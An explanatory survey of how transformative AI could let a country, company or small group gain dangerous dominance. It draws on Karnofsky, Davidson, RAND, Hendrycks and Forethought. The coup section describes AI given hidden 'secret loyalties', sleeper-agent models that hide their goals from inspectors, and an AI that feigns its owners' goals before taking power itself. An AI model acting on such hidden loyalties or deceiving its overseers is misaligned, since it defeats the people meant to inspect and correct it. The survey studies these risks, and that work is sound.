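# Transformative AI and dangerous power imbalances between countries, coalitions or companies

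## What problem did Karnofsky raise in 2023?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, chiefly by automating scientific and technological work. Much of the debate about its dangers concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Another danger is a power imbalance, in which the owners of the best systems might get so far ahead in technology, wealth and arms that one country, coalition, company or group could impose its will and the rest could no longer check it. This danger would remain even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

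In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Accounts of how anyone could get so far ahead often start with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. But several rivals could go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time without any of them dominating, and a state might gain an overwhelming lead in weapons without an intelligence explosion.

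In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, discussed the problem in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He had already written at length about misaligned AI and now wanted to list what else might need attention in advance. He included only issues where early choices could have a lasting effect on the future, and left out those where AI would merely speed up what was coming anyway. Power imbalances came directly after misaligned AI on the list. Karnofsky wrote that the countries or coalitions that led on AI "could become far more powerful than others". He did not use Bostrom's term, and his claim was weaker than world domination.

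### From a head start to dominance

Karnofsky's argument begins with economic growth. For most of history, he argues, more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. In his toy example, eight people have eight ideas, and each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5. Eight units of food become 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205, enough for 205 people with 205 ideas. The loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do research would restart the loop, because money would then buy more researchers directly.

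Karnofsky supposed that such AI might deliver hundreds of years' worth of scientific and technological advance in a few months. A developer a few months ahead of everyone else could then hold technology hundreds of years ahead of theirs. The gap in technology is the lead in time multiplied by the speed-up. A three-month lead would equal 150 years of progress at today's pace if research ran 600 times faster than today, but only one year if it ran four times faster. The advantage might also be brief, since a follower moving at the same speed reaches any given point three months after the leader. The leader has to use those months or find a way to hold the follower back.

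Karnofsky tentatively compared the way technology could lead to power with how a few smallish European states once took over much of the rest of the world. The comparison shows that a technological lead can turn into rule over others, but not how often that happens. The European conquests also took centuries, not months.

Karnofsky argued for the acceleration in detail, in this essay and in earlier ones. He more or less assumed that the leader in AI would also keep a lead in everything AI invents, and in that passage he didn't discuss rivals who copy, buy or steal the results. He also gave no separate argument there that the resulting power would last, although his own test for the list required it. He came closest in another part of the essay, on digital people, meaning computer simulations of particular people. Digital people need not age or die, and whoever ran their virtual world could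 program it to reset if the wrong ruler or religion gained power. Such rule would be very durable, but it depends on a technology well beyond AI that does research.

Even the acceleration is open to dispute, as Karnofsky acknowledged in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. By then he worked for the AI developer Anthropic. He asked listeners to imagine a company that hires a million fast copies of its few dozen best researchers. Sceptics expect little to happen, because experiments need chips and the copies bring none. Karnofsky answered that companies already pay very large sums for a single top researcher, so they must expect talent to help, and that a company with plenty of talent but few chips would turn to methods that need less computing. He granted that discoveries get harder as a field matures, but thought the number of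 new researchers would outweigh this. He put the odds of a full explosion, ending in something like godlike intelligence within a year, at 50/50. Even without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, he would worry that AI research on weapons or robot manufacturing could give someone a big advantage.

### Two responses, and his doubts about them

Countries could strike deals in advance. In Karnofsky's example, two equally matched parties might agree to share resources and territory so that neither has to fear a winner-take-all contest. He did not know what such a deal would look like or whether anyone could enforce it, and he had not seen the idea explored much.

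The alternative is to help a preferred country, coalition or company get there before the others. Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, had called this the "competition" frame and contrasted it with a "caution" frame. People who think in terms of competition focus on who will be making the decisions when the technology arrives, and may try to speed up a favoured government or laboratory. Those who favour caution worry more about haste, and would rather build trust between the major powers and discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI. Actions that look vital in one frame can look harmful in the other, but Karnofsky noted that a cautious person might still want one country to hurry now so that it has a big enough lead to slow down later.

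His ranking of possible futures in the 2021 essay explains why he leaned towards caution. He ranked misaligned AI worst. Next worst was what he called adversarial technological maturity, in which rival coalitions with very advanced technology race to expand, and perhaps fight, and a totalitarian regime might entrench itself for good. Fear of an imbalance could itself cause a war, because people who suspected a rival of seeking permanent control might attack early to prevent it. He ranked negotiated limits higher, and he thought the best outcome was enough coordination to delay every irreversible step while people worked out what they wanted.

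Karnofsky argued in 2023 that it is "enormously important who leads the way on transformative AI", but he distrusted most of what people do about it. He wrote that beating the bad guys is a more stirring cause than avoiding an accident that hurts everyone, and that people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are and to overrate leaders who resemble themselves. He had given another reason in 2021, which was that speeding up one's own side is lucrative and exciting, while caution mostly isn't.

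Karnofsky also saw a problem in finding good decision-makers. He had seen person A try to build transformative AI before person B, for the good of the world, while person B did the same to get ahead of person A. How someone behaves today is weak evidence of what they would do with enormous power. The one test he suggested was to put more trust in people and companies willing to hurt their own chances of leading if that lowers everyone's risk of catastrophe. The test is sensible, but those who pass it are less likely to lead.

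Choosing between countries looks easier, and he thought it "arguably pretty clear" that non-authoritarian ones would be better. But he was nervous about people urging US policymakers to win the race, because he expected policymakers to hear the message about competition and ignore the one about caution. The result could be a national project focused entirely on speed, which could provoke other governments into starting their own. The push might not even secure the lead, because some of those governments could mobilise public money faster than the United States. He thought the US might have better odds if most of the research stayed in private companies.

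### Why he put misaligned AI first, and what he has said since

Karnofsky ended the 2023 essay with the two broad ideas he felt most sure of: it is bad if AI systems defeat humanity to pursue goals of their own, and it is good if good decision-makers end up making the key decisions. He gave priority to misaligned AI partly because he thought it likely by default, and partly because an AI takeover would make the other issues on his list irrelevant. He also thought people could help, because the odds improve as more of them understand the risk, and he considered the danger underrated compared with the easier idea of getting one's own side to transformative AI first. He had big reservations about the most common things people do in response to power imbalances. His ranking therefore reflects both how bad he thought each outcome would be and what he thought a person could usefully do in 2023.

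By July 2025 he gave the two dangers more similar weight. He told 80,000 Hours that concentration of power is what he cares about most in AI. By this he meant that AI systems, or people with bad intentions, could outmatch everyone else combined, including militarily. He still guessed that a human takeover was less likely than an AI takeover, but "maybe not by that much". He thought a human takeover would probably be just as bad or worse, because humans seem more inclined to be vindictive and make others suffer. He also said the people he usually works with had focused a little too much on misalignment.

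Karnofsky's view of national leads had also changed. In 2023 he pictured a deal between equals, but in 2025 he suggested that the United States might get a better deal from a position of strength, because a single defector could win when rivals are nearly tied. He called keeping a US lead a legitimate goal but rejected using it to crush everyone else. He had wondered whether governments could declare that they want to get through the transition without big changes in the present balance of power, which might be easier to agree on.

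Karnofsky has a stake in these questions. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, according to his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and his wife is a co-founder and president of the company. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated that the family's holding was worth tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern about bias legitimate and said people should judge whether what he says makes sense rather than trust him in general.

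His main task at Anthropic has been its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards on a model to how capable the model is. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026 and which moved away from hard commitments of that kind. He defended the change by arguing that responsible developers should not slow down while others carry on. He also does not see the race as a coordination problem, because too many of the participants do not want to slow down. This view serves Anthropic's interests, though that does not make it wrong. If it is right, fewer parties will be willing to sign the kind of deals he imagined in 2023.

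### How others took up the question

In 2025, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours published a profile of the problem, *Extreme power concentration*. The profile ranks it among the most pressing problems in the world, but describes its scope and possible solutions as very uncertain. Karnofsky had written about countries and coalitions, whereas the profile's worst case is a handful of individuals making all the important decisions about the future, whether they gain that power through a government or a company.

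That would be a large change from the present. No country now earns more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in an amount equal to about 0.6 percent of it. 80,000 Hours describes three pressures that could change this and reinforce one another. Small groups might use AI workforces to seize institutions, some actors might grow rich enough to bypass them, and most people might lose the ability to follow events well enough to resist. The profile also explains why such power would last, which Karnofsky's argument does not. Strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting, and a government of AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

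The same profile gives reasons to doubt all this. AI may not become that powerful, the feedback from automated AI research may be weak enough for those behind to catch up, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. Concentration might also lower some other risks, since a sole developer would have no rivals to race. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem and one public grant programme, worth $4 million, but it still advised most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could give ambitious people ideas or set off a scramble for power.

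Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider sample of experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people finished. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Power centralization ranked fourth in severity, almost level with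 the top three.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Same, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

When Saeri and colleagues asked all respondents to pick their top three concerns from the full list, 23.5 percent chose power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. Misalignment was at about 17 percent for catastrophe under business as usual, nearly the same as power centralization. These similar figures do not refute Karnofsky's ranking, because the scale's top category includes both a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity.

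The 18 percent figure covers more than the event Karnofsky had in mind. The category is called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition includes growing inequality, so an expert who feared only inequality could still give it a high score. The 95 percent interval runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. The respondents study AI risk but have no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. The numbers are better evidence of how seriously specialists now take the subject than of what will happen by 2030. One respondent called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn risk of all, because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which adds to their advantage.

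## Could one country or coalition turn an AI lead into lasting dominance?

A country could dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy grew so fast that all the others became negligible. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He called his conclusions tentative and set aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

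### Outgrowing everyone else

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times larger today will still be eight times larger in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all human work. Output would then pay for more labour, in a loop like the one Karnofsky described, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

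Davidson describes the accelerating path with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t). Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. As an illustration with invented numbers, let k be 0.001 and let two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20:

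| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |

The larger country starts out growing at 3 percent a year and the smaller one at 2 percent. By year 30 the rates are 30 percent and 5 percent. Soon after year 33 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so the equation can only describe growth before some physical limit takes hold.

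The equation also treats each country as self-contained, and Davidson's first objection is that countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A would-be leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Davidson thinks this is plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and an eightfold rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would take the US share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. China might also pass half if it led on AI, especially if the most advanced systems required a huge industrial build-up.

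Davidson doubts that dependence on foreign suppliers would stop a country with more than half of world output from keeping its lead. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a United States cut off from the Dutch company ASML would have to reinvent ASML's chip-making machines. But even if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if output doubled every year it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that kept it ahead.

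Davidson also considers whether the leading bloc would hold together. If 51 of 100 equal players can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Players who foresaw this might refuse to start. He doubts this fear would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

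### Can followers copy fast enough?

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers through trade, copying, hiring, publication or theft. Copying is easier than discovery. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt what others had already invented. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build just by announcing the model with a graph of how performance rose with computing power.

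Secrecy would also be expensive. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and American AI companies would make enormous profits by selling their systems abroad. Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers in German factories on how to build new robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make, leaving the country poorer in the short run. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led coalition would be most likely to try this, by extending its controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized the government might also try.

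The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks technology would spread between countries too slowly to matter during an intelligence explosion, because spying and copying happen at human speed. If one country's research ran at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need months to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Spies would also learn less, since few humans inside the leading project would still know anything worth stealing.

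Davidson replied that copying would also speed up if the followers had capable AI of their own or could buy it from the leader. He accepted that a follower six months behind might be too slow while the explosion lasted. But he expected the gains from better software to run out eventually, leaving everyone with similar AI while robots and factories still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expects the two kinds of growth to overlap, so that the leader would own most of the useful machinery before anyone caught up. Much depends on how quickly an automated industry could double in size. Followers would have time to catch up if doubling took about a year, as Davidson estimates for the early period, but not if it took a month or two.

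Even a country that outgrew all the others might not stay ahead, because technology would eventually reach its limits and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that claiming resources in space could keep it ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90 percent of world output and took 90 percent of the solar system's resources would keep its position after its technological lead was gone. It is less clear whether a country with 60 percent of output could take nearly everything, since the others would have good reason to stop it.

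### RAND's model of compounding leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, models whether a follower can catch up by copying a leader whose gains compound. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its economic lead feeds its own growth, so that the lead keeps widening and the follower cannot catch up. Having this advantage does not necessarily mean that the leader can coerce anyone.

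The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their chips and data centres. Some versions also include ordinary capital. Copying tends to close the gaps. But they can also widen, because better AI gets used more, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

In the simplest version of the model, with plenty of hardware and fast investment, whether a lead compounds depends on four quantities. T is the yearly rate at which the technology gap would change by itself, and D is the same rate for the gap in use. A negative rate means that the gap shrinks. β is how strongly use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. A lead fades only if T + D is below zero and T × D is greater than β × ρ.

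In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, T and D are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. T × D (0.0625) is larger than β × ρ (0.005), so the lead fades. In another example, T and D are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. T × D (0.04) is then far smaller than β × ρ (0.81), so the lead grows even though the technology leaks quickly and there is no intelligence explosion.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random for 4,000 simulations. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years. The lead faded in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If two blocs start level, one must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other to open a gap that large in 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap widened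 so slowly that the leader was only 30 percent richer on average after 20 years. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how often leads faded.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) included an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the others, the leader reached that gap by spending its extra income on hardware. Only two depended purely on the loop between use and learning, because a shortage of hardware usually limits how much use can expand.

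These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew T evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 and counted any positive value as an intelligence explosion, so about 62 percent of the runs had one from the start. Nearly 80 percent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 5 or 6 percent of the rest. A reader who considers an explosion unlikely should give much more weight to the lower figure.

The upper limit for T also depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma assumed that automating AI research would make the leader's software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement would matter for the overall quality of its technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after the follower's copying. The last assumption is close to what Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about. If almost all of the speed-up leaked to the follower, T would be near zero or negative and extreme gaps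 would be rare.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it waited to act until the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its infrastructure construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

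| Late response by the follower | Extreme gaps averted, with an explosion | Extreme gaps averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial helped more when it began earlier, at a smaller gap, averting about a quarter of the extreme outcomes even with an explosion. Without an explosion, the follower seems to have time to wait and see, but that result comes from just over 80 runs. A bloc with a fifth of its rival's income would also probably struggle to cut off the rival's chips. In present-day chip controls, the leader restricts the follower, so the table does not show how well those controls work.

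### Weapons, deterrence and pre-emption

Wealth alone does not let a country rule over a rival with nuclear weapons. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. To dominate such rivals completely, a country would need a way to neutralize their nuclear arsenals.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two levels of military advantage that advanced AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure or with much better drones, but they would keep their nuclear deterrent. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that deterrent as well. AI might help find submarines and mobile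 missile launchers, or help build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. The paper does not show that any of these weapons is feasible. It argues that an advanced AI could speed up all military research, including work on weapons nobody has thought of.

The main obstacle to lasting dominance is that nuclear-armed rivals may act before the leader overtakes them. A country that expects its enemy to have a working missile shield next year has a reason to strike this year, even if the enemy says the shield is purely defensive. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases show only that people find pre-emption tempting.

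Hendrycks and his co-authors think this fear could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state would know that a bid for dominance would lead its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They argue that the AI powers are already in this position because large AI projects are easy to damage. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend giving clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

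The arrangement has weaknesses even if states want it to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising, partly because it would slow both sides, but warns that it could only delay the most advanced systems and that it risks military escalation. If AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only a missile attack, and that threat is far more dangerous to make and less credible. Rivals would also need to notice a decisive advance in time, which could be difficult because much of an intelligence explosion could take place in software, and outsiders might see little more than a busy data centre. Nuclear weapons therefore make it harder for a country to dominate others peacefully, but war becomes more likely if a country tries to escape that constraint.

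### How fast can institutions change?

All of these routes depend on better AI turning quickly into factories, income or weapons. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question whether it will, though they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast. They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit how quickly AI has these effects. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether changing the rules could make drug testing faster and more efficient. Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

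Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that current systems can drive an explosion. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks where a computer or an expert can easily check the answer, at which it has improved rapidly. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test as models improve. A full explosion would require open-ended research, but one round of tests on systems that companies have since replaced is weak evidence about the next few years.

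If their argument also holds for countries, slow adoption mostly helps the follower. If hospitals, ministries and factories need years to reorganise around each advance, a country whose best model is several months ahead may gain only a small lead in output before the follower has a similar model. In Sytsma's terms, ρ would be low. But institutions differ between countries. A country that reorganised quickly might pull ahead with slightly worse AI, and a government that feared for its survival might put AI into its army long before its hospitals were ready to use it. Slow institutions are a stronger reason to doubt sudden economic dominance than to doubt a sudden military advantage, provided the weapons need little from the rest of the economy.

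### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China, the two leading countries, are close for now. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, reports estimates from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell to 6 percent in June 2026, from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. The Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for coding agents, and Moonshot, also Chinese, then released a strong model. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

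Percentages like these are a poor measure of dominance. A few points on a test can represent a small or large difference in ability, and they do not show how long the follower would need to close the gap, which is what the theories above depend on. By that measure China looked weaker in November, when *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Nine months matters little now, but if research ran 100 times faster, it would be worth 75 years of progress at today's pace.

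Ahmed blames this partly on export controls. If the controls leave Chinese companies short of chips, the hardware gap in Sytsma's model will widen, but the companies will also have a stronger reason to get more out of each chip. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American companies, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, with Chinese ones, which take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. The analysts did not claim to know which approach would win.

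Ahmed also cites a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Davidson had listed distillation among the ways technology leaks, since foreign developers can buy access to a company's AI and use its outputs to train their own.

The United States could make distillation harder by restricting those sales. The companies would lose revenue, as Davidson expected with any attempt to stop diffusion. A crackdown would also achieve little if Chinese developers owed most of their progress to their own research. Either way, distillation helps a follower approach the best existing model much more than it helps the follower overtake it. If the export controls and the crackdown hold, Chinese release dates and test results over the next year should give some indication of how much China had relied on American chips and models.

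## Could a company or a few people take power?

A lead of a few months could also matter between companies in the same country. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that such a lead might make a company more powerful than its own government.

### When the state depends on one company

Cotra starts from the idea that defending against AI takes AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This is already true of software, where AI finds so many security flaws that developers need AI to fix them in time. Auditors may soon need it to spot AI-assisted fraud. Cotra expects that every country's military will eventually depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI.

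This dependence is less dangerous while several companies sell AI of about the same quality, since a government can use one company's system to check another's. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But once AI can do AI research as well as people can, it would improve far more in a few months. She thinks there is a good chance that the company in front then would quickly build AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. If that company were Anthropic, people might have to rely on its model, Claude, to protect them from Claude itself.

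A company in that position could sell its AI to the government but train it to obey the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command. Cotra compares the result to a government run by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra acknowledges that both outcomes require very fast progress. If AI made research five times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 15 months of ordinary progress. A government with only the second-best system would be at a disadvantage, but probably not helpless.

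Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly described a similar outcome to his staff. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (The News International, 2026) repeats an account from the technology news site The Information. In one of Altman's scenarios, a developer's AI learns to improve itself, and the developer uses its overwhelming economic power to deprive its rivals of hardware. Altman called this "terrible" and said he preferred international oversight, but he also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. A developer can therefore have a reason to race even if it does not want to dominate anyone.

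The government might also step in long before any of this. One of Cotra's readers, who comments as Linch, thinks it much more likely that the state will partly or fully take over AI companies. The executive branch would then control when models are released and what goals developers train into them. Linch does not find this reassuring, because it would concentrate power in the government instead.

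### Could a company outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it kept its technology from spreading. He also asked whether a company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might take the lead by automating AI research first, then protect that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality mental labour. But an economy also needs factories, machines and robots, and the company would have to own more than half of those before a competitor caught up.

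Davidson puts the physical capital of the rest of the world at about $400 trillion. The company could not buy that much, since even $1 trillion a year is more than the US government spends on physical capital. It would have to use machines to build more machines. Davidson generously supposes that the company begins with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before its monopoly ends. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach 1 × 2⁹ = $512 trillion. The same sum with slower doubling gives very different results:

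| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time needed to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | under 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | over 4 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | over 8 years |

Starting with more money would not help much, since a company that began with $10 trillion in capital would still have to double it about every seven weeks. The calculation keeps the rest of the world fixed at $400 trillion, so any growth elsewhere would make the task harder.

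Davidson originally thought such fast growth was unlikely, because he estimated that capital would take about a year to double at first. He later decided that he had made this estimate for the wrong moment, because the company would be using the much better AI that exists just after a software intelligence explosion. He now finds it more plausible that capital could double fast enough, though his essay still concludes that a company is unlikely to outgrow the world.

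It is easier for a company than for a country to act as a unit and refuse any sale that would help others catch up. The company's main problem would be the government, which would have strong national security reasons to step in as the company built up industry that could also produce weapons. Davidson expects the company to respond by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases in court and making officials depend on its services.

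The monopoly would also be hard to get. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A company that wanted most of it would have to win over or outbid three of the richest firms in the world, one of which develops frontier AI itself. Raising the starting capital is more plausible. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Anthropic could not simply turn that valuation into factories, since it reflects the profits investors hope for, but investors are already willing to bet on that scale.

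### How a few people could seize a state

If a small group could take over a country that was already powerful, it would not need to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could make this possible even in an established democracy. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. According to the report, the people most likely to attempt one are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

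Even dictators have always needed other people, and soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. Someone with an army of obedient machines would need far fewer people. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that scholars model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. An officer who thinks the rest of the army will stay loyal to the government has a good reason not to join a coup. The post argues that democracies rely on legitimacy, professional norms and the power of many people to block a decision, and that all of these work only if a plotter needs many people to cooperate.

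According to the report, AI could remove this check through singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one person or small group above the law. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this by default, since people will press for military and government AI to follow the law. But even leaders who are not planning a coup have reasons to want obedient systems. In one of the report's scenarios, an army in a tense rivalry hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, who is commander-in-chief, insists on the robots' obedience, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders, even though no one planned a coup.

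Someone might also deliberately give an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one actor's interests. The report's main concern here is company leaders, especially if they have replaced their staff with obedient AI. No employee would then be in a position to notice the company building a secret loyalty into its next model. That model might help design later ones and pass the loyalty on to them, and the armed forces might eventually use a compromised system.

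Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them. These models do not show that a secret loyalty could survive several generations of models and then an army's inspections. Forethought expects careful testing before any military use, but it fears that a company far ahead in technology could hide things that inspectors would not know how to find.

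The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI worker. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers. This assumes that AI will by then be as efficient as the human brain for the same amount of computation. If it is not, the total would be much smaller. A few executives or officials could keep such a workforce to themselves for security reasons and use it to work on weapons, hacking or political strategy. They might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

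The three dangers make one another worse. A head of state with exclusive access to the best strategic advice could work out how to get loyal AI into the military. A chief executive with exclusive access to the company's strongest systems could use them to hide an AI's secret loyalty from everyone else's tests. Replacing the company's employees with openly obedient AI would remove the people who might have reported it.

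A coup in the country that led on AI could have consequences well beyond its borders. If rapid progress gave that country extreme dominance over the others, whoever seized its government would gain that dominance too. The new rulers could also stop companies from sharing technology abroad, and use AI to replace the people who had helped them. But rivals with nuclear weapons would have the same reasons to resist, and might be more willing to act against a government they considered illegitimate.

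Forethought acknowledges that all of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. AI with singular or secret loyalties would be of little use to a plotter until governments or armies used AI in important roles, so slow adoption would leave people in place who could still refuse. Slow adoption would give less protection against exclusive access, because a company could develop weapons without first persuading any ministry to automate. Forethought thinks a coup would be much easier if a single project were far ahead, but it still sees a serious risk with several equally advanced companies, since executives and senior officials could exploit the positions they already hold.

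A company or a few people could take power even if their AI were not safe. If it only pretended to share the plotters' goals, their coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself.

### Losing the check without a coup

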